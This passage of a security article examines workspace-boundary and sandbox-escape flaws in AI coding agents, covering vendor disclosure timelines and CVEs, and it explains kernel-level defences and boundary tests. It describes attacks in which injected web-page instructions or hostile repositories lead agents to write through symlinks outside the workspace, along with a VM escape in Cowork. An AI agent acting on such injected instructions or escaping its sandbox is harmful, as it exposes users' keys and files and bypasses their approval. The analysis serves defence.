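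Critics add that users have little choice about whether to trust a folder. Immersive Labs notes that anyone who declines the trust dialog can't use Claude Code in that folder, and Mindgard, another security company, makes the same complaint about Antigravity.

Anthropic's argument is strong if the link came in a hostile project that Ana trusted from the start. It is weaker if Ana wrote the project and the agent created the link after reading an injected instruction on a web page, because she trusted her own folder and never decided whether to trust the attacker. The approval prompt is then the only point at which a person could stop the write, so it has to be accurate.

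Immersive Labs argues that trusting a repository is different from trusting every pull request opened against it, a distinction Anthropic's trust model doesn't make. Immersive Labs suggests that the agent should ask the user for trust again whenever a configuration file has changed.

It also matters whether the program could have obtained the missing information itself. Wiz reports that Claude's reasoning had identified the file as a link, while the prompt still gave only the link's name. A remark in the model's reasoning can't replace a path check, but the agent program can normally get the link's target from the operating system before showing the prompt. It is reasonable to make Ana decide whether she knows a project's author, which the program can't determine, but much less reasonable to make her guess where a path leads.

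It is unclear whether an accurate prompt would change users' answers. Penligent cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Most prompts are harmless and should be approved, so this figure doesn't show how many users would approve a write to `~/.ssh` if they saw the path. A trial that showed the real target to only some users would answer the question, but Wiz doesn't report one. If people approved just as often either way, vendors would do better to refuse such writes than to reword the prompt.

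The evidence so far favors the critics on approval prompts and Anthropic on the configuration of a project that was already malicious when the user trusted it.

None of this helps when a product writes to the file before the user approves. According to Wiz, three of the six products did this. One of them, Amazon Q, offered only a button to undo the change.

### Where each vendor draws the line

Anthropic's advisories show that it accepts some reports of attacks that rely on a malicious repository. The Git worktree flaw received a CVE even though, according to the security company Rapid7's entry, an attacker needed the user to clone such a repository. In most of the cases Anthropic has accepted, Claude Code acted without a confirmation it should have asked for, or against a rule the user had set. The advisory in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-6853 · Npm · @Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code* (2026)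 describes writes to protected folders "without user confirmation". In its changelog in February 2026, Anthropic also listed a security issue that allowed certain commands to run before the user had accepted the trust dialog.

Jha's *Breaking the Workspace Boundary* describes a timing flaw, reported in July 2026, that let Claude Code write outside the workspace without a prompt for that location. Anthropic rated the flaw high severity two days after receiving the report and paid a bounty in August. Jha could not confirm a fix.

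Anthropic, Google and AWS differ on flaws that depend on a user trusting a hostile project. Anthropic does not count what follows from that trust as a vulnerability. Google does, but lowers the severity. When Cohen and colleagues reported two ways out of Antigravity's restrictions, Google classed both as valid vulnerabilities but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. It explained that one of them required social engineering or a user who trusted a repository containing an injection. AWS assigned a CVE to a flaw that depended on such trust. Its June bulletin also covers CVE-2026-12957, which allowed commands in a project's configuration files to run automatically once the user had trusted the workspace.

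Google's AI bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for reports, also excludes prompt injection as such, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. When Antigravity was new, Google also kept a list of known issues that could not earn a reward, though it said it was working on them (Willison, 2025). The list makes an exception: ndevtk (2026), in *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)*, quotes Google as asking for a report if the policy for running terminal commands automatically is off. That is sensible, because a user who turns the policy off has been promised that commands will not run automatically.

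Cursor's position has moved the most. On 23 February 2026 it rejected both flaws Ravia had reported, saying its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers, even ordinary and reputable ones. Ravia's team went directly to Cursor's security staff, who reopened the reports three days later.

In July 2026 Cursor defended a broader rule, that problems which depend on malicious input already being present generally fall outside its bounty programme. Mindgard had reported in December 2025 that, on Windows, Cursor could run a program named `git.exe` from a project's top-level folder as soon as the user opened that folder. Cursor's *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* calls this out of scope under a "shared responsibility model", in which customers choose which repositories, prompts, external content and MCP servers to bring in.

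Taken literally, that rule would exclude nearly every flaw in a coding agent's boundary, including the two that Cursor had just rated as critical. Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* objects that responsibility can only be shared if the software shows users the decisions they are expected to make, and in this case opening a folder ran a program without a prompt. Cursor recommended its workspace trust feature as the protection. But Cursor's *Agent Security* states that the feature is off by default and that its restricted mode breaks AI functions, so it protects users mainly by disabling the features they installed Cursor to use.

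Mindgard also says that a company may decide for itself which reports to pay for, but that customers need to know whether it will change the code. Vendors tend to treat these as one question. Cursor did change its code, and since August 2026 it has looked for Git only outside the open folder. It asks users to install version 3.13.25 or later.

OpenAI likewise closed Cymulate's report on the missing `.codex` directory but fixed the flaw. Vendors evidently fix some flaws they call out of scope, but they are less likely to publish advisories for them. Without an advisory, an administrator can't tell which version is safe.

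### When Cursor fixed the link flaw

Wiz and Ravia independently found Cursor's link flaw but disagree about when Cursor released the fix. Wiz's timeline lists the release on 5 June 2026, while Ravia says the fix was in version 3.0, released on 2 April.

Ravia's date is correct. Wiz's own table and MITRE both list 3.0 as the fixed version, so the fix date is the day 3.0 came out. SiliconANGLE's *Cursor refreshes its vibe coding platform with focus on AI agents* (2026) covered the launch on 2 April. On the same day, Henry (2026) complained on Cursor's forum that a major update had arrived with no word about what was new. Ravia says the flaw received its CVE number on 5 June, and Wiz's timeline seems to combine the release with the CVE assignment.

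Cursor 3.0 fixed at least five sandbox escapes: the two that Ravia reported, and those involving hooks, renamed Git directories and Docker. Cursor's *3.0 · Changelog* covers the new interface, faster display of large files and a fix for the Enter key in a settings box, but no security fixes, so it would not have helped anyone get the date right.

### From report to fix to public notice

The table uses the first dated public notice of each flaw. A dash means that there is no exact date to count from.

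| Flaw | Reported | Fixed | Days to fix | Public notice | Days from fix to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, working directory (CVE-2025-59532) | – | 18 Sept 2025 | – | 19 Sept 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Code, missing settings file (CVE-2026-25725) | 5 Jan 2026 | 21 Jan 2026 | 16 | – | – |
| Antigravity, an earlier bypass | 6 Jan 2026 | 28 Feb 2026 | 53 | – | – |
| Cursor, working directory (CVE-2026-50548) | 19 Feb 2026 | 2 Apr 2026 | 42 | 6 June 2026 | 65 |
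| Cursor, link (CVE-2026-50549) | 19 Feb 2026 | 2 Apr 2026 | 42 | 6 June 2026 | 65 |
| Cursor, hooks (CVE-2026-48124) | – | 2 Apr 2026 | – | 15 June 2026 | 74 |
| Cursor, Docker (CVE-2026-73218) | – | 2 Apr 2026 | – | 11 Aug 2026 | 131 |
| Antigravity, link | 26 Feb 2026 | 22 May 2026 | 85 | 8 July 2026 | 47 |
| Amazon Q, link (CVE-2026-12958) | 5 Mar 2026 | 27 May 2026 | 83 | 23 June 2026 | 27 |

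The Codex date is when the code changed. CyberScoop gives the dates for the earlier Antigravity bypass, for which Google paid a bounty. For the two flaws Ravia reported, the notice is a warning in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47155 · Undefined · Undefined* (2026), which appeared 19 days before the official record of the link flaw. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) and *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) give the dates for hooks and Docker. Cohen and colleagues had listed what looks like the same Docker flaw as fixed on 20 July, which would cut its delay to 109 days.

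Each of these fixes took less than three months, which is respectable for products that had to keep working for many users in the meantime. The delays between fix and disclosure are harder to defend. OpenAI published its working-directory flaw a day after changing the code, while Cursor's users learned of the same mistake in their product more than two months after the fix.

Attackers can look for a quietly fixed flaw by comparing the old and new versions of a program, which weakens the argument that a quiet fix gives people time to update before attackers read about the flaw. Also, a company that postponed Cursor 3.0 because of its redesigned interface had no way of knowing that it was postponing critical security fixes too.

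### Exploitation and automatic updates

There is no public evidence that anyone has used these flaws in an attack. Action1's *CVE-2026-50549* says nobody has reported verified exploitation of either Cursor flaw that Ravia found. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) shows that the Amazon Q flaw was not in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities in June, and puts the estimated chance of exploitation below 1 percent. OffSeq, which runs sensors to detect attacks, had recorded no traffic aimed at the Amazon Q flaw.

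Network sensors are good at detecting attacks on servers, but here the attack is a file write on a developer's laptop, made by a program the developer started. Unless someone is monitoring that file, the write looks like ordinary work.

Attackers have targeted coding agents in settings where the agents are easier to reach. GMO Flatt Security reports real attacks on misconfigured versions of the workflow that runs Claude Code in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service. An attacker who can send text to such a workflow doesn't have to wait for a developer to clone a repository. These attacks exploited a different kind of flaw, but they show that attackers are interested in coding agents.

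Automatic updates are the main protection for most users. AWS told Wiz that its language server updates itself unless the customer's network blocks the update, and that reloading the editor triggers it. Many Amazon Q users could therefore have had the fix for almost four weeks before the bulletin appeared. Anthropic likewise says in its advisories that users on standard automatic updates already have the fix, and tells everyone else to update manually.

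After a notice is published, the users still exposed are mostly those who control which version they run, such as companies that test each release before deploying it or build the agent into a fixed container image. They depend on advisories, so a late or missing one harms them most. AWS also asks anyone who maintains a modified copy of its code to apply the fixes, since automatic updates don't reach those copies.

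Wiz published details of both flaws 144 days after its second report to Augment and 128 days after its report to Windsurf. Neither vendor has announced a fix, so users can't rely on automatic updates for protection. Until that changes, it is safer to use either product on unfamiliar projects in a virtual machine that holds no keys or credentials.

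## Designs that enforce the boundary more reliably

A typical file tool resolves a path, decides whether to allow it, and then opens the file in a separate step. The decision can be wrong, or the file system can change before the tool opens the file. A program can avoid both problems by giving the kernel a directory and a path together. The kernel then opens the file only if the whole lookup stays below that directory.

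### Opening files from a directory handle

A directory handle is a file descriptor for an open directory. Since version 5.6, Linux has had a system call, `openat2`, that takes a directory handle, a path and flags that restrict how the kernel resolves the path. With the flag `RESOLVE_BENEATH`, the call fails if any step of the lookup leaves the directory. According to the manual page, *openat2(2)*, the flags exist mainly so that trusted programs can restrict untrusted paths. A file tool could use them like this:

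```
# once, at the start of the session
workspace = open the directory the user chose

# for each request
file = openat2(workspace, path, RESOLVE_BENEATH | RESOLVE_NO_MAGICLINKS)
on EXDEV:            refuse, because the path leads outside
on EAGAIN:           try again a few times, then refuse
on any other error:  refuse
```

This code doesn't compare path prefixes, and the kernel treats `shop-old` and `shop` as different directories. The same lookup checks the path and opens the file, so there is no gap between check and use. If another process moves directories during the lookup and the kernel can't verify that a `..` stayed inside the allowed directory, it returns `EAGAIN` and opens nothing.

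To create a new file, the program adds the usual file-creation flag, and the kernel resolves the path and creates the file in one operation. If the path ends in a dangling link, the kernel follows it and rejects the request if the link leads outside the boundary. Because there is only one lookup, a path can't fail to resolve during a check and then succeed when the program writes to it.

(The second flag in the code blocks magic links, special entries under `/proc` that can lead directly to an object outside a container. `RESOLVE_BENEATH` currently blocks them too, but the manual advises programs to set both flags because that may change.)

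Two related flags behave differently, even though they also look suitable. `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` treats the workspace as the root of the file system, and `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` refuses every symbolic link in the path. Ana has added `ui`, a relative link to `src`, and `lib` is an absolute link to the same directory. The table shows what each flag does with her files.

| Requested path | `RESOLVE_BENEATH` | `RESOLVE_IN_ROOT` | `RESOLVE_NO_SYMLINKS` alone |
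|---|---|---|---|
| `src/app.js` | Opens the file | Opens the file | Opens the file |
| `../notes/todo.txt` | Refuses | Looks for `shop/notes/todo.txt` | Opens the outside file |
| `shared/todo.txt` | Refuses | Looks for `shop/home/ana/notes/todo.txt` | Refuses |
| `lib/app.js` | Refuses | Looks for `shop/home/ana/shop/src/app.js` | Refuses |
| `ui/app.js` | Opens `src/app.js` | Opens `src/app.js` | Refuses |

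`RESOLVE_BENEATH` is the best fit, but it rejects all absolute links, including `lib`, which leads to a directory in the workspace. After a refusal, the program can resolve the path itself and, if the real file seems to be in the workspace, request it again from the same handle by its real path. The kernel checks that request too, so a mistake in the program's own code can't cause an escape.

Models often supply absolute paths, which `RESOLVE_BENEATH` also refuses. The program therefore has to remove the workspace's path from the front, which is another text operation. But if it wrongly removes `/home/ana/shop` from `/home/ana/shop-old/src/app.js`, the kernel looks for `-old/src/app.js` in the workspace and finds nothing.

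`openat2` only opens files. To delete or rename one, a program can open its parent directory with `openat2` and then use a call that takes a directory handle and a single name.

### Library support in Go and Rust

Few programmers will want to use `openat2` directly, since the standard C library on most Linux systems has no function for it. Neil (2025), in *Traversal-resistant file APIs*, introduced a more convenient form in version 1.24 of Google's programming language Go:

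```go
root, err := os.OpenRoot("/home/ana/shop") // once per session
f, err := root.Open(requested)             // for each request
```

The `os.Root` type represents a directory. Its functions follow relative links that stay inside that directory and refuse any path that leads outside it. Neil's rule of thumb is that code joining a fixed directory to an externally supplied file name should probably use `os.Root` instead. By that rule, nearly every file tool in a coding agent should use something like it.

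On Unix systems, `os.Root` looks up the path with `openat`, an older family of calls that open a file from a directory handle but don't confine the lookup. So the library has to enforce the boundary itself, and its developers have made mistakes too. Go's *Improper access to parent directory of root in os* (2026) describes a flaw that let a program open the directory just above the root, though not the files in it. In another flaw, CVE-2026-27139, a race meant that listing a directory could reveal the size and modification time of files outside the root, but not their contents.

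The most serious of the three was CVE-2026-39822. The library relied on `O_NOFOLLOW` to stop the kernel from following a link at the end of a path, but a trailing slash makes the kernel follow it anyway. The library now removes trailing slashes before the lookup and records them separately. Go's developers also added tests that run each operation with and without `os.Root` on many combinations of files, directories and links, then compare the results. Go's *Vulnerability Report* (2026), published on 7 July, lists 1.25.12 and 1.26.5 as the fixed versions. A Go program includes its own copy of the library, so developers have to rebuild the program with one of these versions or a later one.

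`RESOLVE_BENEATH` would probably have prevented the trailing-slash flaw, because the kernel checks every step of the lookup, including the last. Neil expected later versions of `os.Root` to use `openat2`, but his reason was speed. Even with these flaws, a shared library is a better place for the check than each agent's own code, because a single correction then fixes every program once its developers rebuild it.

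Rust has a similar library, cap-std, whose `Dir` type guards against `..`, links and absolute paths. On Linux 5.6 and later, it opens a file with a single `openat2` call. The current version, 4.0.3, also supports macOS, FreeBSD and Windows. The library protects only code that uses it, so a tool in an agent that still calls Rust's ordinary file functions has no protection.

The boundary is harder to enforce in JavaScript. Neil notes that even Go's `os.Root` is open to races when a Go program runs on Node.js, because Node.js lacks the `openat` calls. An agent written in JavaScript can call a small component in another language, or move its file operations into a sandboxed process.

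### Limits of directory handles

Platform support is uneven. FreeBSD 13 has an equivalent of `RESOLVE_BENEATH`. It replaced an earlier flag that a bug had left effectively insecure. On systems without such a flag, libraries generally have to open one directory at a time, as `os.Root` does. According to Go's design proposal, every modern Unix system has `openat`, and Windows has a counterpart.

Hard links also defeat this method, because they contain no path for the kernel to follow. A program can refuse to write to files that have more than one name, but this would also block writes to the files that pnpm shares between projects.

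Bind mounts are another exception. An administrator can use one to make an outside directory appear inside the workspace, and neither `RESOLVE_BENEATH` nor `os.Root` blocks access through it. Neil considers this acceptable because ordinary users can't normally create bind mounts, though they can create links. On Linux, `RESOLVE_NO_XDEV` prevents crossing any mount, but this can break working systems, according to the manual. `os.Root` also doesn't block device files or the special files under `/proc`, according to the library's documentation (Go, 2024).

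A directory handle also doesn't protect files inside the workspace, such as the agent's settings or anything a deny rule covers. For those, the program still has to check which file it has opened before it reads or writes.

### How three sandboxes apply their rules

Shell commands still need an operating-system sandbox. Seatbelt, bubblewrap and Landlock all check file access in the kernel, but they attach their rules to different things.

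| | Seatbelt | bubblewrap | Landlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule applies to | A path | A mounted file or directory | A file or directory itself, whatever its name |
| A link that leads outside | The kernel follows it, then checks the real path | The kernel follows it in the sandbox's own view, where the target is read-only or missing | The kernel follows it, then looks for a rule on the target or a directory above it |
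| A file that doesn't exist yet | A rule can name it | Needs a placeholder to mount over | Can't have its own rule |
| A read-only file in a writable directory | Yes | Yes, with a second mount | Not by adding an exception |
| Child processes | Inherit the limits | Inherit the limits | Inherit the limits |

Seatbelt can easily protect a settings file that doesn't exist, but its rules have to use real paths. If a user's `~/.claude` directory is a symlink to another folder, a rule for `~/.claude` alone would not match. Anthropic says Claude Code therefore also blocks writes to the real location.

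According to bubblewrap's documentation, the tool has no ready-made security policy, and the level of protection depends entirely on the arguments the agent program passes to it. The documentation also warns that a sandboxed process may be able to misuse anything the program mounts in the sandbox, such as a socket for sending requests to other programs.

To write a Landlock rule, a program opens a file or directory and passes the handle to the kernel. *Landlock LSM* (Salaün, 2026) explains that the kernel attaches the rule to the inode, its internal record of that file or directory. The rule therefore still applies if someone moves the directory, and a program can't write a rule for a file that doesn't exist.

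Landlock's rules can only grant access. According to *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a set of rules allows an action if any rule along the path allows it. If `shop` is writable, so is `shop/.git`, and no further rule can make it read-only. To keep `.git` read-only, an agent has to grant access to smaller directories one by one or combine Landlock with mounts. This may be part of why OpenAI replaced Landlock with bubblewrap in Codex, which needs several read-only directories inside a writable workspace.

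Landlock prevents a sandboxed command from gaining more access to a file by moving it or creating a new hard link to it in another directory. For example, a command with read-only access to `notes` can't create a hard link in `shop` to a file from `notes` and then write through it. In bubblewrap, the same attempt fails if the workspace is a separate mount, because Linux doesn't allow hard links between mounts.

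Landlock can't yet stop a process from changing a file's permissions, owner or timestamps, so a command could make Ana's files outside the workspace unreadable without opening them. A read-only mount in bubblewrap blocks such changes.

Landlock's protections also depend on the kernel version. The first two versions of Landlock couldn't stop a process from emptying a file, and the ninth was the first that could restrict connections to sockets that have a path, such as Docker's. Salaün recommends using whatever protections the kernel supports, which makes sense for most programs. A coding agent should also tell the user which protections are missing, since the user may be relying on them instead of approval prompts.

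A child process can inherit open files and directory handles from its parent, along with the sandbox limits. Landlock doesn't restrict files that a process opened before the limits took effect, and a process in a bubblewrap sandbox can use a directory handle from outside to get out. An agent program that uses directory handles should therefore close them in the child process before the command starts.

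By default, Landlock restricts only the thread that requests it and that thread's future children, not other threads already running in the agent's process. Since Landlock's eighth version, a program can restrict all its threads at once. On older kernels, it has to apply the limits before it starts any other threads.

### File tools and commands in one sandbox

Bolin's change to Codex's patch tool is a model for the other file tools. The agent program can start a small helper process in the same sandbox as shell commands and send it the path and the new content.

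Starting a process for every edit takes time, but one helper can handle many requests. On Linux with Landlock, the helper can also open a file and pass its file descriptor to the agent program. The descriptor keeps the helper's limits on operations such as emptying the file, even though the agent program is not sandboxed.

The program still needs its own path check to decide when to ask the user, but a mistake in that check no longer determines what the agent can write. If the user approves a write to `notes/todo.txt`, the program can start a second helper whose sandbox allows writes to only that additional file.

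Anthropic's sandbox runtime runs the entire Claude Code process inside Seatbelt or bubblewrap, so the same restrictions apply to commands and file tools. But the agent's login details and settings are then inside the sandbox too, so they still need separate protection.

### Containers and virtual machines

The outer boundary can also be a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic compares the options by what they isolate and how much work they take to set up:

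| Option | What it isolates | Setup effort |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox runtime | The whole Claude Code process | Low |
| Ready-made development container | The development environment | Medium |
| Custom container | The development environment | Medium to high |
| Virtual machine | A full operating system | High |
| Cloud session | A full operating system on Anthropic's servers | None |

A container uses the host's kernel but has its own view of the file system. If Ana mounts only `shop`, her SSH keys have no path inside the container. The container protects very little if she mounts Docker's socket, or if she mounts her whole home directory because a tool needs one file from it.

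Containers can also weaken a sandbox inside them. Bubblewrap can't always create a fresh `/proc` in a container, and Anthropic's workaround exposes information about the container's other processes. Anthropic says to use the workaround only when the container already provides enough isolation.

A virtual machine has its own kernel, so a process in it can reach the host's files only through a shared folder, a service on the host or a flaw in the virtualization software. Most products have shared folders and host services, so these become the boundary that developers have to check.

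Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs commands in a local virtual machine. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) summarizes two weaknesses in the Windows version that the security company Armadin reported in July 2026. A program already running on the user's computer could misuse the host service that manages the virtual machine. It could then run commands with full control inside the virtual machine and remove its network restrictions. Anthropic replied that this is not a security issue, because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

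That reply is mostly convincing for file access, because the attack goes from the host into the virtual machine, and a program running as Ana can already read her files. It would be less convincing if a sandboxed agent on the same computer could contact the service, because that agent doesn't have Ana's full access.

Later that month, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had shown the Mac version of Cowork could escape its restrictions and access files on the Mac. Anthropic partially mitigated the problem. A virtual machine is still a stronger boundary than a path check, provided that Ana shares only the project folder with it.

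Anthropic's cloud sessions have no direct access to Ana's computer. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how these sessions also keep her GitHub token away from the agent. A separate proxy checks each push, including whether it goes to the right branch, before adding the token. Claude Code's local sandbox now has a similar feature called masking. A command sees a placeholder for a password or token, and a proxy outside the sandbox replaces it with the real value in requests to permitted sites. An attacker who makes the command print the token gets only the placeholder.

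### What sandboxing costs

The best published figure comes from Anthropic's internal testing, where sandboxing reduced approval prompts by 84 percent because commands in the sandbox could run without approval. The reduction would probably be smaller for a project that depends on Docker or a database, because Docker and database commands often have to run outside the sandbox.

Few speed measurements are available. Neil says `os.Root` can be much slower than ordinary file functions for paths with many directories, but gives no figures. An agent usually spends far longer waiting for the model than opening files, so the difference is unlikely to matter except when the agent searches a large project.

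Broken tools are probably the biggest cost. Anthropic lists several that fail in Claude Code's sandbox:

| Tool | Problem | Workaround | Still sandboxed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jest, a test runner, with the file watcher Watchman | Watchman doesn't work in the sandbox | Turn Watchman off | Yes |
| Git over SSH on macOS | Can't log in to the sandbox's proxy | Use HTTPS | Yes |
| `gh`, `gcloud` and `terraform` on macOS | May fail to verify certificates | Run them outside | No |
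| Docker | Doesn't work in the sandbox | Run it outside | No |
| Most database drivers | Ignore the proxy and have no other connection | Run the command outside | No |

The last three workarounds reduce security as well as convenience. Vendors could therefore make agents safer by getting common tools to work inside the sandbox, even if the sandbox stays the same.

### Tests for a maintainer

A maintainer can check the whole boundary with a small set of automated tests. The tests should call the tools directly, because a model's refusal could hide a faulty check. They should use disposable files with known contents and check those contents afterwards, since an error message doesn't prove that nothing changed.

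Each test needs to cover every applicable operation, such as creating, editing, moving and deleting, on each supported operating system. In tests with links, a sandboxed command should create the link before the file tool uses it. Each request that should be refused also needs a matching one that should succeed, such as one using a relative link within the workspace, because otherwise a tool that refuses everything would pass.

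Some tests can pass for the wrong reason. In the test for a dangling link, the missing file's parent directory must exist, or the write will fail whatever the program does. The test for an unreadable directory must not run as root, the administrator account, because root can normally read everything. Many automated test systems use root by default.

Tests like these rarely catch a race, which may take thousands of attempts to trigger. For races, the maintainer should check in the code that each operation uses a directory handle or runs in the sandbox.

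The table uses Ana's files and assumes `/home/ana/shop` is the only writable root. "Asks" means the prompt shows the real path and nothing changes until the user agrees.

| Test | Write request | Expected from the file tool | Expected from a sandboxed command | Past flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling prefix | A file in `/home/ana/shop-old` | Refuses or asks | Write fails | CVE-2025-54794 |
| `..` | `src/../../notes/todo.txt` | Refuses or asks | Write fails | CVE-2025-62353 |
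| Link to a file | `docs/setup.md`, a link to `notes/todo.txt` | Refuses or asks, and `todo.txt` stays the same | Write fails | CVE-2025-55345 |
| Link to a directory | A new file in `shared` | Refuses or asks, and no file appears in `notes` | Write fails | CVE-2026-39861 |
| Dangling link | `today.log`, a link to a missing file in `/home/ana/logs` | Refuses or asks, and no file appears in `logs` | Write fails | CVE-2026-32055 |
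| Unreadable parent | A link to a file in an outside directory that the program can't read | Refuses | Write fails | CVE-2026-50549 |
| Model-chosen root | A file in `notes`, with `notes` as the command's working directory | Refuses or asks if given the same path | Command may start, but the write fails and the writable roots stay the same | CVE-2025-59532, CVE-2026-50548 |
| Missing settings file | The agent's project settings file, first with only the file missing, then with its directory missing too | Refuses or asks | Write fails, and no settings file remains afterwards | CVE-2026-25725 |
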